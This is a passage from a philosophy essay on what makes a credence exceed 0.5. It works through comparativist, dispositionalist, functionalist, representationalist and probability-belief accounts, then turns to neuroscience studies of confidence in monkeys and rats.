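This is hard to maintain if the difference affects what people choose. Suppose Mira is offered a choice between a ticket that pays $3 if there is intelligent alien life and one that pays $2 if there are only microbes. If each dollar matters equally to her, the tickets are worth $0.60 and $0.70 on the first of the two probability functions for her three states, so she chooses the second ticket. On the second function they are worth $0.84 and $0.64, so she chooses the first. Elliott uses a similar example to argue that there can be a real difference between people who order propositions in the same way. A comparativist can reply that anyone with such definite preferences would also differ in how she compares alien life with coin tosses. That may well be true of most people, but expected utility theory doesn't require it.

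Coin tosses don't help with another of Elliott's examples. Suppose exactly one probability function p fits Mira's ordering, but she has read so much sceptical philosophy that she is never certain of anything. Her credence in any proposition X is 0.98 × p(X) + 0.01, so she has a credence of 0.99 in logical truths and 0.01 in contradictions. She prefers $90 to a gamble that pays $100 if a logical truth is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false, because the gamble has an expected value of only 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89. A comparativist has to say that she has the same credences as someone who is certain of logical truths, which would make her choice irrational given her credences. Joyce has warned against objections that change the scale of credence without adjusting the formula for expected utility. Elliott answers that Mira's case is a mere change of scale only if her lowest degree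 of confidence has to be no confidence at all, which comparativists have not shown.

The sceptical Mira's credence stays on the same side of 0.5, because 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.5. Another of Elliott's examples turns credences of 1/3 and 2/3 into 1/4 and 3/4, which changes their ratio from two to three but also leaves 0.5 fixed. These objections are therefore a greater threat to the claim that Mira is twice as confident in one thing as in another than to the claim that her credence exceeds 0.5.

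### When people order propositions badly

Ordinary people can break de Finetti's conditions, too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many people who read a description of a woman called Linda judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. Suppose Mira makes the same mistake and is more confident in intelligent alien life than in alien life. Alien life is either intelligent or not, so if her credences were additive, her credence in unintelligent alien life would be negative. Yet it seems to make sense to ask how much more confident she is in intelligent alien life than in alien life.

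When a person's comparisons of confidence don't fit any probability function, Stefánsson suggests that we might use the cardinal information in the nearest ordering that does. Elliott replies that this may give the wrong answer about that person. Suppose Mira considers two groups of alternatives, one of 100 and one of 101, and finds all the alternatives equally probable. She might still be just as confident that one of the 100 will come true as that one of the 101 will. This is a mistake, but her preferences may reflect it exactly. A nearby probability function would misdescribe both the mistake and the choices it leads to.

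If ratios of confidence consist in comparisons with duplicates, the explanation should presumably also work for people who are not ideally rational, which counts against restricting comparativism to those who are. *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott 2020) develops Ramsey's suggestion about equally likely alternatives and investigates how far comparativists can relax their conditions. The main requirement is that when we assign fractions to propositions in this way, each proposition gets only one fraction, and the fractions match the order of Mira's confidence. She can meet this requirement and still violate Scott's condition, or even be more confident in some propositions than in a logical truth.

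However, Elliott also proves that, given minimal assumptions, the analogy with adding lengths fails if an agent doesn't meet the requirement. On natural assumptions, people who make the mistake about Linda don't meet it. So comparativists cannot explain these people's ratios of confidence by the usual method. They can still say whether such a person thinks alien life is more likely than not, since that is a single comparison. It is less clear that they can describe this judgment as a credence above 0.5, because that equivalence relied on additivity.

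### Ratios grounded in preferences

If the order of Mira's confidence doesn't settle some ratios, her preferences might settle them. Elliott proves a theorem to this effect in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*. He treats preferences and comparisons of confidence as separate kinds of fact, and turns Savage's definition of "more probable than" into a constraint on how they relate.

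Suppose Mira is exactly as confident in alien life as in its absence, and more confident in microbes alone than in intelligent alien life. Here are three probability functions that fit her ordering:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alien life | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only microbes | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |
| Intelligent alien life | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Units of utility on intelligent life worth one unit on no alien life | 3 | 4 | 5 |

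The last row gives an exchange rate. Suppose Mira is indifferent between getting one unit of utility if there is no alien life and getting three if there is intelligent alien life. Then no alien life must be three times as probable for her as intelligent alien life. Much as Ramsey did, Elliott first puts outcomes on an evenly spaced scale of utility, using her preferences among gambles on an event she considers as likely as not. He then uses exchange rates to find the ratio between the probabilities of any two states. If the rates are consistent with one another and there are enough outcomes to compare, exactly one probability function makes her an expected utility maximiser, and it also fits her ordering. Many expected utility maximisers don't satisfy Elliott's conditions, but he needs only that someone could.

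Perhaps a comparativist could add comparisons conditional on some assumption, such as how confident Mira is in intelligent life given that there is some alien life. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* checks this suggestion. Conditional comparisons single out the first function, but they are the same for the second and third, which still lead to different preferences.

Elliott compares confidence with density. Putting two equally dense objects together doesn't make an object twice as dense, so we can't explain ratios of density by combining duplicates. We explain them by how density relates to mass and volume, without concluding that density is less real than either. Likewise, ratios of confidence can get their meaning from how confidence and utility together produce preferences, even if confidence doesn't consist in preferences.

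This seems to explain well how such ratios can be meaningful, but it relies on outcomes being equally valuable in every state. Suppose the first column gives Mira's real credences, but outcomes matter 9/8 as much to her if there are only microbes, and 3/4 as much if there is intelligent life. She will then trade prizes at the rates in the second column, and Elliott's method will assign her the wrong ratios. But it will not assign her a credence above 0.5 when her real one is below 0.5, or the reverse, because the probabilities must also fit her comparisons of confidence.

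### What the comparisons consist in

De Finetti and Savage reduced comparisons of confidence to preferences between bets. If comparativists do the same, they face the same problems as preference-based theories, including those raised by the Zen monks and by the version of Mira who cares twice as much about comfort in an inhabited universe. Konek contrasts this reduction with Joyce's view that a comparison of confidence is a judgement about what is true. On Joyce's view, these judgements help to explain preferences but don't reduce to them.

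Someone who agrees with Joyce might take these judgements as basic and explain only where the numbers come from. But numbers may fit an agent's judgements or preferences without describing anything real. Hájek points out that we could also represent Mira's preferences by the strengths of voodoo spirits at war inside her. Konek replies that anyone giving an account of credence must first say what role the numbers have to play, and then show that some numbers play it.

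Konek proposes epistemic interpretivism, on which Mira's credences are the estimates of truth that make the best sense of her comparisons. A true proposition has the value 1 and a false one 0, and an estimate is better the closer it is to the proposition's actual value. Konek imagines a grandmother who predicts the weather from the feeling in her bones and the behaviour of her cows. She thinks rain this evening is more likely than not, and a weather app gives it a probability above 50%. The app's estimates make sense of her opinion even if she has never seen them. Nobody needs to have made the estimates, just as the rings of a tree provide an estimate of its age without anyone counting them.

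To find Mira's credences, we look for the estimates that recommend her comparisons as strongly as possible and, if there are several, choose those closest to being rational. We don't use her preferences. The account also applies to people whose comparisons fit no probability function. Take the Mira with five states, and suppose that estimates recommend being more confident in whatever has the higher estimate. The best estimates must then be higher for alien life than for its absence, because she is more confident in it, so they can't be perfectly additive. Whether the estimate for alien life exceeds 0.5 depends on how we measure distance from rationality, which Konek leaves open. So although Mira thinks alien life is more likely than not, it is less clear that her credence in it exceeds 0.5.

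Konek's account starts from Mira's comparisons and doesn't explain why she has them. They might consist in dispositions to reason in certain ways. For example, if she is more confident that there is alien life than that there isn't, she may assume there is when she draws further conclusions, and be more surprised to learn that there is none than that there is some. But such dispositions seem to involve more than how she ranks propositions by confidence. Suppose a detector is right three times out of four, whether or not there is alien life, and it reports that there is none. If Mira's credence in alien life was 0.6, it should fall to 1/3, making her more confident that there is none. If it was 0.8, it should fall only to about 0.57. She might have made the same comparisons before the report in either case, but she would reason differently after it.

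A comparativist could add facts about evidence to the comparisons. Elliott thinks these facts might distinguish people whose comparisons are the same, but would then explain part of what the order alone was supposed to explain.

Mira might instead be comparing feelings of confidence. This proposal faces the earlier problem of explaining why the intensity of a feeling should guide her choices or respond to evidence. It also threatens the claim that comparisons come first. If she is more confident in alien life than in snow because one feeling is stronger, then each feeling has its own strength, and the comparison is true because of those strengths. The same would be true if the strengths belonged to inner states that she doesn't feel.

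## The view that credences and utilities are inner states

Realists think Mira's confidence in alien life is a state inside her that helps to cause her choices. They think she is more confident in alien life than in snow because the first of these inner states is stronger than the second.

Their main argument relies on the claim that Mira picks the gamble on alien life because she is confident that there is alien life, an explanation that constructivists had to give up. Nothing explains itself, so her confidence can't consist in her picking that gamble.

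This refutes only the view that her confidence is the choice itself. A dispositionalist identifies her confidence with a disposition to choose, and dispositions explain things too. We can say that a glass broke because it was fragile, even if being fragile is just being disposed to break easily. This explains little, but we do learn from it that the cause lay partly in the glass and not only in an unusually hard knock.

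The argument is stronger when we consider several effects at once. Suppose Mira reads on Monday that astronomers have found promising gases in the atmosphere of a distant planet, and she becomes more confident that it has life. By Tuesday she would choose different gambles, be less surprised if life were discovered there, give her niece different advice about what to study, and draw different conclusions about how life begins. If one inner state changed on Monday and produces all these effects, that explains why they changed together. If her confidence is just the collection of these dispositions, something else has to explain it.

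A dispositionalist can reply that something other than confidence explains why Mira's dispositions go together, presumably some state of her brain. In the same way, the structure of glass explains why it both shatters when dropped and chips when knocked. Both sides then accept that there is such a state, but disagree about whether "confidence" refers to it or to the pattern of dispositions it produces. The dispute is not only about words, because we can imagine agents who have one without the other.

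### Confidence as a causal role

Functionalists hold that an inner state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Injury and heat cause pain, and pain causes groaning and avoidance. Evidence causes confidence. Mira's confidence in alien life affects what else she concludes and what she hopes for, and it combines with her desires to produce choices. Elliott's structural realism fits this approach, with a decision theory describing part of the causal role.

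Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, explains why functionalists define mental states partly by their causes. Many functionalists, such as David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, wanted to define mental states without using mental terms. They couldn't do this by referring to behaviour alone, because beliefs and desires produce behaviour only together. The physical causes of these states further constrain the definitions.

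Suppose two descriptions fit Mira's preferences, one with a credence of 0.4 and one with 0.57. To choose between them, a functionalist looks for the state that changes when she reads about alien life and that would make her surprised by its discovery. Interpretivists also appeal to her evidence and reactions, but they ask which assignment makes the best sense of her. Functionalists require that she actually have a state that responds to what she reads and would cause her surprise.

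Her confidence in alien life is a credence above 0.5 if it plays its role more strongly than her confidence that a fair coin will land heads. Her confidence in heads marks the midpoint because it plays the same role for heads as her confidence in tails plays for tails. If her confidence in alien life plays the role more strongly, she would rather bet on alien life than on heads, and she would be more surprised to learn that there is no alien life than to see the coin land tails. If it plays the role exactly as strongly as her confidence that at least one of two tosses will land heads, her credence is 0.75.

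An agent's responses to evidence provide a way to measure her confidence without relying on her choices. Suppose Mira knows that a detector is three times as likely to report "no life" if there is no alien life as if there is. If that report would lower her confidence that there is alien life exactly to the midpoint, her confidence beforehand is 0.75. If a ratio of one and a half would be enough, it is 0.6. This method assumes that she responds correctly to evidence, much as Ramsey's method assumes that she maximises expected utility.

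Surprise is a less reliable measure of credence. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability below one in a million, yet Mira wouldn't be surprised by a jumbled one. A functionalist therefore can't equate a low credence with a disposition to be surprised, and has to consider the credence's whole functional role.

### Dispositions to think and feel

Schwitzgebel's account also appeals to dispositions, but it includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave. In his example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge if he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to draw conclusions, such as that the fridge isn't empty. To have the belief is to match this pattern well enough, just as to be hot-tempered is to match a pattern of reactions.

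No single disposition is necessary for having a belief or credence. If Joe is stingy, he may tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer, but this doesn't count against his believing that he has some. Similarly, if Mira hates gambling and refuses every bet on alien life, we can set aside her refusals and judge her credence by her other dispositions.

As Joe's confidence falls, he matches the pattern less well. He hesitates to say that there is beer, would be less surprised to find none, and tells the guest he will check instead of offering a beer. But we can't calculate a credence by counting how many dispositions fit. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, whose son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend, yet she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She partly matches both the pattern for believing that he smokes and the pattern for believing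 that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel denies that this amounts to a modest degree of confidence such as 0.6, because she is quite confident in each situation.

On this account, a credence above 0.5 requires the right kind of partial match. Mira, for example, would say that there is "probably" alien life, but not that a coin will "probably" land heads. She would plan more for the discovery of alien life than for proof of its absence, and would be more surprised by the proof. These reactions wouldn't reverse with her mood or setting.

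Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of someone's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Mira's surprise is therefore part of her confidence, not an effect of it. He also leaves out the causes of belief, and allows the dispositions to involve other beliefs and conscious experiences, because he isn't trying to explain the mental in other terms. He wants to say when it is appropriate to ascribe a belief, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask which account of belief is metaphysically correct. For someone who does ask, his account seems to describe Mira's confidence very well without explaining why the parts of that confidence go together.

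### Representations that come in degrees

Many philosophers think that believing something involves having a mental representation of it. On Jerry Fodor's theory, the representation is a sentence in a language of thought. It counts as a belief if it is in the "belief box", meaning that it guides reasoning and action as beliefs do. Schwitzgebel doubts that this account suits degrees of confidence. If Mira has some low or middling credence in every proposition on which she has no settled opinion, she may need a representation of every proposition.

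Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, answers that only active degrees of belief require representations. Hardly anyone has considered whether half of 888,888,888,888 is 444,444,444,444, but most people are disposed to be confident of it once they do. Likewise, if Mira has never wondered whether there is life within fifty light years of Earth, she has no representation of that proposition, only a disposition to form one and to be confident in it to some degree. A conditional credence can also be a disposition to have a certain degree of belief in one proposition on coming to believe or assume another.

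Rowbottom mentions that the representation involved in an active degree of belief might have two components, one for the proposition and one for the strength. But this doesn't explain what makes the strength 0.7. Even if we found "0.7" written beside "alien life" in Mira's head, this alone wouldn't be a credence of 0.7, because the number might measure her doubt, in which case she would be confident there is no alien life. We would have to find out how she uses the number.

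Rowbottom describes several uses of degrees of belief. They help us settle on full beliefs, as when someone who can't find her car considers whether a thief took it or she is on the wrong floor, and usually comes to believe the possibility she is most confident in. They guide bets on things we don't believe. Rowbottom would gladly bet a dollar at a million to one that someone will walk on Mars in the next fifteen years, although he doesn't believe it. They also guide plans we may never carry out, such as a chess player's replies to moves her opponent might make. A representationalist can say that Mira's credence in alien life is above 0.5 if the strength component gives the existence of alien life more weight in these uses than its absence. This is a functionalist answer, although the representation may explain how she can reason about alien life at all.

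Rowbottom finds it too simple to say that Mira believes something when her credence in it is above 0.5, disbelieves it when her credence is below 0.5, and suspends judgement when her credence is exactly 0.5. Mira might suspend judgement about whether one coin will land heads, whether another will, and whether both will. Her credence that both will should be 0.25, which this rule counts as disbelief.

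An animal can also behave as if it had degrees of belief when it may have none. In an experiment that Rowbottom discusses, J. David Smith and Jonathan Schull trained rats to distinguish a repeated tone from one that alternated between two pitches. The rats could also skip to a new tone. They didn't skip more often when the two pitches came closer together, although monkeys and dolphins do in similar experiments. Peter Carruthers thinks that rats have degrees of belief but lack a mechanism for holding back when two plans are almost equally strong. Rowbottom suggests that they may have only full beliefs, which become less reliable as the tones become harder to tell apart. A rat that is right on 70% of difficult trials might be moderately confident each time, or completely convinced each time, even when it is wrong.

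### Credences as beliefs about probability

The number might instead be part of what Mira believes, just as a length is part of what someone believes when they believe that a bed is two metres long. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson develop the view that having a credence of 0.6 in alien life is believing that alien life is 0.6 likely, and that having a high credence in it is believing that it is likely. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, agree that the degree is in the content of the belief and not in the attitude. On this view, Mira's credence exceeds 0.5 if she believes that alien life is more likely than not.

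Defenders of the view take the probability to be evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. They can't use Mira's own credence, because that would make the account circular. They can't use a frequency either, because, as David Christensen objected, someone who is 0.4 confident that a student cheated needn't have any thought about how often students of some kind cheat. Buchanan and Dogramaci illustrate evidential probability with a fair coin that someone has already tossed to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. The objective chance of heads on the next toss is now 0 or 1, but if this is all you know, the evidential probability is 1/2.

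This view offers an attractive explanation of what is wrong with having credences of 0.6 in alien life and 0.7 in its absence. Lennertz (2025) explains in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that our beliefs should be consistent, and that probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 for a proposition and its negation contradict the laws of probability. He grants that this explanation works only if the ordinary notion of probability obeys those laws, which needs an argument. The view also makes sense of complicated opinions. Mira might think that if Mars is at least twice as likely to have had oceans as not, then alien life is 60% likely. A belief can have that content, but it is hard to say which single proposition she would have to be 60% confident in.

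One objection concerns disagreement. Suppose Mira thinks alien life is likely on her evidence, and an astronomer thinks it is unlikely on his. Both could be right, so they don't seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that a belief about evidential probability isn't about any particular person's evidence, and that whoever assesses it should use the evidence she has at the time. So Mira and the astronomer should each judge the other to be wrong. On this account, whether Mira's belief is true depends on the assessor's evidence, but whether she has the belief plausibly doesn't.

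Rowbottom objects that children can be more or less confident before they have any idea of probability. For example, a boy might be willing to run across a wooden bridge but only walk across a glass-bottomed one. Moon and Jackson think even a fairly young child can believe that Sally is probably at the mall. Their view may be right about children who can talk, but it is less convincing for infants and animals.

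Konek has an example in which a person's credence differs from her belief about evidential probability. In one version, someone who knows whether there is alien life tells Mira only that it exists if and only if the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is from 0 to 5. Mira has no idea what the digit is. Six of the ten possible digits would mean that there is alien life, so her credence in alien life should be 0.6. But the definition of pi settles the digit, so her evidence conclusively supports either alien life or its absence. Mira knows this, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, and does not believe that it is 0.6.

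Lennertz replies that Mira can accept that the probability is 0.6 without believing it. To accept something, in this sense, is to rely on it for some purpose. We might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, although we believe Einstein's theory. Lennertz also describes a diner, Zelda, who calculates the right tip several times and gets $45 and $55 alternately. She is short of time, so she accepts that it is $50, though she knows this is wrong. If accepting a probability is enough for having a credence, Mira's credence is 0.6. If belief is required, she doesn't have that credence but acts as if she did. Lennertz leaves both options open, though he suspects there may be a reason to prefer the second.

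Neither option seems satisfactory. If belief is required, Mira's credence in alien life isn't above 0.5, even though she would take the gamble on alien life and be more surprised by its absence. If acceptance is enough, we need to explain why she accepts 0.6 and not 0.3. Presumably it is because she is more confident that the digit is between 0 and 5 than that it is between 6 and 9. But she knows that the evidential probability of each is 0 or 1, so this is the same kind of confidence we were trying to explain.

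Moon and Jackson's notion of probability suggests a different reply. In their example, Fred considers whether 567 × 123 = 69,741. Before he multiplies, he can correctly say that this is very unlikely, although it is a mathematical truth. In the same sense, alien life might really be 0.6 likely for Mira, and she could believe that it is. But we would then have to say what makes it 0.6 likely for her. Moon and Jackson offer four rough analyses without committing themselves to any, and two of these refer to how confident an ideal or properly functioning thinker would be in her situation. If we used either of those two to explain credence, we would be explaining confidence in terms of confidence.

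### What it is to want the bed more

Realists about utility also need to say which state is Mira's desire for the bed, and what makes it strong or weak. The most common answer is that a desire is a state that moves a person to act. Mira values the bed over the floor if her desire for the bed would move her more strongly than her desire for the floor when she believed she could have either. We can assign numbers to the strength of her desires by finding which gamble between the bed and the floor moves her as strongly as the certainty of the sofa.

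A motivational theory has trouble with desires about things no one can influence. Mira may want there to have been life on Mars a billion years ago, but she can do nothing to bring it about. Perhaps she would act if she believed she could, but someone who believed she could change the distant past would differ from Mira in many other ways.

Others connect desire with pleasure. On one version, wanting the bed is expecting more pleasure from it than from the alternatives. But people want things from which they expect no pleasure, such as their children's happiness after their own deaths. More plausibly, wanting something involves finding the thought of it pleasant, or being disposed to feel pleased at the news that it is true. This version also covers life on Mars. But the intensity of these feelings may not match utility, which concerns what Mira wants all things considered. A vivid thought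 of the bed might please her greatly even if she had firmly decided to leave it for an elderly guest.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder held that desire is a state of the reward system, and that motivation and pleasure are its typical effects. On his view, to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, so that getting it strengthens whatever led to it. Many models of learning use a signal equal to the value of what an agent gets minus the value she expected. If Mira expects a value of 0.5, the signal is +0.5 for the bed, +0.1 for the sofa and −0.5 for the floor. The gaps between these signals match the gaps between her utilities, so the signals provide, without relying on her choices, the comparison of differences that expected utility needs.

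But the reward system may be only one influence on what Mira wants all things considered. If a drug strongly reinforced her habit of taking it while she sincerely wanted to stop and kept trying to, the reward signal would be large, but it would be odd to conclude that the drug had high utility for her. A functionalist about utility might therefore say that the role of valuing the bed includes effects on motivation, feeling and learning, and that a state plays this role if it typically has most of these effects. Whether human brains or machines have any such state is a separate, empirical question.

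### The lookup table and the weather watchers

Two thought experiments separate behavioural dispositions from the inner states that usually produce them. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line.

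We can imagine a similar machine that makes Mira's choices. Its table lists the option she would choose for every possible history of evidence and offers. Even with two possible inputs at each step, histories of up to twenty steps would require more than two million entries. Still, the machine would take the gamble on alien life whenever Mira would, and would change its choice after the same evidence. If credences were dispositions to choose, the machine would have all of Mira's credences.

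This is hard to accept, because nothing in the machine corresponds to being confident that there is alien life. The table has separate entries for a gamble with the bed as its prize and one with money as its prize, and someone could change either without affecting the other. When Elliott argued that the Zen monks' credences would show if their desires changed, he held their beliefs fixed and varied their desires. We can't do that here, since the machine has no separate states for beliefs and desires. A common cause would explain why Mira's dispositions changed together on Monday. The machine's dispositions have no such cause, or have one only in the programmers who wrote the table.

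Block needed only the possibility of a machine with a large enough table, because a theory of what credences consist in should apply to possible agents as well as actual ones. A dispositionalist therefore can't answer him by objecting that no one could ever build the machine. Schwitzgebel can give a better answer by pointing out that the machine presumably feels no surprise and draws no conclusions, so it matches only the behavioural part of the pattern.

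Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are creatures rooted in one place who have thoughts, feelings and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. They differ from the Zen monks, who could act but want nothing. A weather watcher may hope for sunshine, think rain more likely, and feel pleasantly surprised when the sun comes out.

Whether a weather watcher would take shelter if it had legs depends on what nervous system we imagine connecting its desires to its legs, and many different systems are possible. If we choose the one that makes it act sensibly given its beliefs and desires, we already assume that it has those beliefs and desires.

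Schwitzgebel treats the weather watchers' inability to act as an excuse for not behaving like believers, since they still have the thoughts and feelings characteristic of belief. The case is harder for a functionalist, because Lewis allowed a state to be a belief in one unusual person if it plays the right role in most people, and no weather watcher ever acts. The functionalist could say that the links with evidence, reasoning and feeling are enough. These links could even explain what it is for a weather watcher to have a credence above 0.5 in rain, namely that it would take evidence against rain to make the creature equally confident in rain and no rain.

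If the lookup table and the weather watchers are both possible, dispositions to choose are neither sufficient nor necessary for having credences. One might doubt that the weather watchers are possible, since it is unclear what would make a state a desire for sunshine if it could never influence action. The lookup table is easier to imagine, because we can say exactly how it works.

### Confidence without a definition

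Eriksson and Hájek, who devised the Zen monk example, concluded that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept. In their view, we can't define it by bets, preferences or anything else, but we understand it well enough to use it in a theory of rational belief and decision, much as geometry uses points and lines without defining them. A primitive concept can still have informative connections with other concepts, so a primitivist can agree that confident people tend to bet and that evidence tends to make people confident.

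Something can ground the facts a concept describes even if the concept has no definition. Mira's confidence, for example, might depend entirely on her brain even if no one could define confidence in neural terms. So primitivism doesn't explain what makes it true that her credence exceeds 0.5, but implies only that we shouldn't look for the explanation in a definition.

Roger Clarke disagrees that credence is an everyday notion. In an exchange with Julia Staffel, *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), he argues that it is a technical concept that generalises the ordinary concept of belief, as the concept of an ellipse generalises that of a circle. An ellipse has a precise definition, so if Clarke is right, whoever introduces the concept of credence should explain how it extends the ordinary concept of belief.

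Even if confidence is an everyday notion, the scale from 0 to 1 isn't. A primitivist can say that being more confident in alien life than in its absence needs no further explanation, and that "above 0.5" describes this comparison. That gives the 0.5 threshold a definite meaning, but it assumes that credences are additive. Eriksson and Hájek wanted to use credences to state probabilism as a requirement that people can violate. If the scale itself guarantees additivity, nobody can violate that part of the requirement. If it doesn't, the comparison alone can't fix the threshold.

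A primitivist could instead use the fair coin to give 0.5 a meaning, though she would be explaining it by a further degree of confidence that she doesn't define. For numbers such as 0.6 and 0.7, she would need more chance events or an account of what different degrees of confidence do.

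## What measurements inside brains and language models show

If Mira's credence is a state inside her, we might be able to measure it in her brain. This would help most when her preferences fit two credences on opposite sides of 0.5, such as 0.4 and 0.57. A neuroscientist who found the signal that tracks her credence could check whether her credence was above or below 0.5.

If functionalists are right about what confidence does, the signal the neuroscientist is looking for should change when Mira gets evidence about alien life, and it should predict which gambles she takes. Altering the signal should also change those choices, since a signal can predict a choice without helping to cause it. Some level of the signal must also correspond to a credence of 0.5. A signal for utility needs no such midpoint, but the differences between its levels must match differences in how much she wants things.

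Neuroscientists have mostly studied opinions simpler than those about alien life, such as a monkey's opinion about which way some dots are moving.

### Monkeys that could decline a bet

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, had two rhesus monkeys watch moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two directions. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. It got a drink if it was right and a brief time-out if it was wrong. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay. Choosing this target always earned a drink, but only about 80% as much as a correct answer did.

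The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were right more often than on trials where it wasn't offered, even when the motion strength was the same or the experimenters replayed identical dots. So the monkeys were responding to something that varied inside them from trial to trial, and not only to what they had learned about which displays were hard.

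A monkey's choice between the two directions, like Mira's choice between two tickets, is a better test of whether its credence is above 0.5 than its choice about the sure reward. The sure reward doesn't test that threshold, because a monkey that picks the direction it finds more likely always has a credence of at least 0.5 in its answer. If it also values the drink in proportion to its amount, and we ignore the time-out, it should take the sure reward whenever that credence is below 0.8. At 0.7, for example, it would take the sure reward even though it thought its answer was more likely right than wrong.

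While the monkeys did the task, Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain area that helps plan eye movements. A neuron's firing rose as evidence favoured its own target and fell as evidence favoured the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, firing stayed at intermediate levels, even before the third target appeared. When the motion was the same across trials, random variation in firing also predicted whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

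In Kiani and Shadlen's model, the signal starts at a neutral value and drifts up or down as evidence accumulates. The neutral value is a natural midpoint because the two directions are equally common. The other levels can each correspond to different probabilities, depending on how long the evidence took to accumulate. The model therefore uses both the level and the elapsed time to calculate the logarithm of the odds, log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the credence. This is 0 when c is 0.5, about 1.1 when c is 0.75, and about −1.1 when c is 0.25.

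On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Two clues that each double the odds move a credence from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5, which are equal steps in log odds. Yang and Shadlen (2007) found something similar in monkeys that had to combine clues from several shapes. The firing of the monkeys' parietal neurons revealed the addition and subtraction of probabilistic quantities. If brains use log odds, we can still describe their credences as numbers between 0 and 1, since by Elliott's criterion both scales can describe the same state.

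### Altering the signal

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, passed weak electric currents through 63 sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys, where neurons respond to motion in particular directions. The monkeys then more often reported motion in the direction that the stimulated neurons respond to. They also took the sure reward less often when the dots moved that way, and more often when the dots moved the opposite way. At sites where the current strongly affected which direction they chose, it also strongly affected when they took the sure reward (the correlation was 0.87). The current seems to have worked like extra motion on the screen, rather than making the monkeys less sure in general. When the experimenters used a current ten times as strong at eight of the sites, the monkeys became less accurate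 and took the sure reward slightly more often, on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

This experiment altered the monkeys' evidence, not the parietal signal that accumulates it, so it resembles showing Mira a misleading telescope reading more than adjusting her confidence directly. Experiments that silenced the parietal area have had mixed results. Leor Katz and colleagues reported in 2016 that silencing it hardly affected monkeys' judgements of motion. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found in 2022 that it did bias decisions, but that the bias faded while the neurons were still silent, apparently because other areas compensated. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), Zylberberg and Shadlen found that parietal neurons carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey reports it. But neurons can carry information that the rest of the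 brain doesn't need. It would be rash to identify a monkey's confidence with the activity of these particular neurons, though functionalists can allow several areas to share the role.

In a more direct test, reported in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort odours into two categories, making the task harder by using odours near the boundary. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired as models of confidence predicted. When rewards were delayed, the rats were willing to wait longer if they had more reason to be confident. Kepecs and other colleagues later silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. Kepecs told Medical Xpress (2014) that the rats were as accurate as before and waited as long on average, but that their confidence no longer guided how long they waited.

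So the rats could still tell which category was more likely, but their waiting no longer depended on how much more likely it was. They may have lost their degrees of confidence and kept only the comparison, or kept both and lost the connection between confidence and waiting. *Metacognition* describes a related disagreement, in which Kepecs and Mainen equate confidence with the evidence that supports one choice over another, while Yeung and Summerfield emphasise processing after the choice.

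### Confidence or expected reward?

In the dots experiment, a correct answer always earned the same drink and a wrong one earned nothing. If we set the utility of the drink at 1 and that of nothing at 0, the expected utility of an answer equals the monkey's credence that it is right, so a signal for credence and a signal for expected utility would rise and fall together. Inferring Mira's credences from her choices raised the same problem of two unknowns, and measuring brain activity doesn't automatically solve it.

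Kiani and Shadlen consider this alternative. They reply that the objective expected reward of an answer rises with the strength of the motion, whereas the firing hardly depended on motion strength when the monkeys turned down the sure reward. But they also equate the monkey's subjective expected value with certainty. A better test would be to double the drink while keeping the evidence the same, which should increase a signal for expected utility but not one for credence. Some brain areas may carry only a mixture of the two. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* reports evidence from human brain scans that the orbitofrontal cortex combines value and confidence in one code.

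Some neurons also track value when confidence isn't at issue. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, and used the choices to work out how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other. If a monkey were indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, some orbitofrontal neurons would fire about equally whichever it chose, despite the difference in taste and amount.

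These neurons fire more as value increases, so differences in their firing rates might show how differences in value compare, which a utility scale requires. But we would have to check this against choices between gambles, because a monkey's second drop of juice may be worth less to it than its first. Padoa-Schioppa later found that such neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can correspond to a small value in one session and a large value in another. This doesn't matter within a session, because the zero and unit of utility are conventional.

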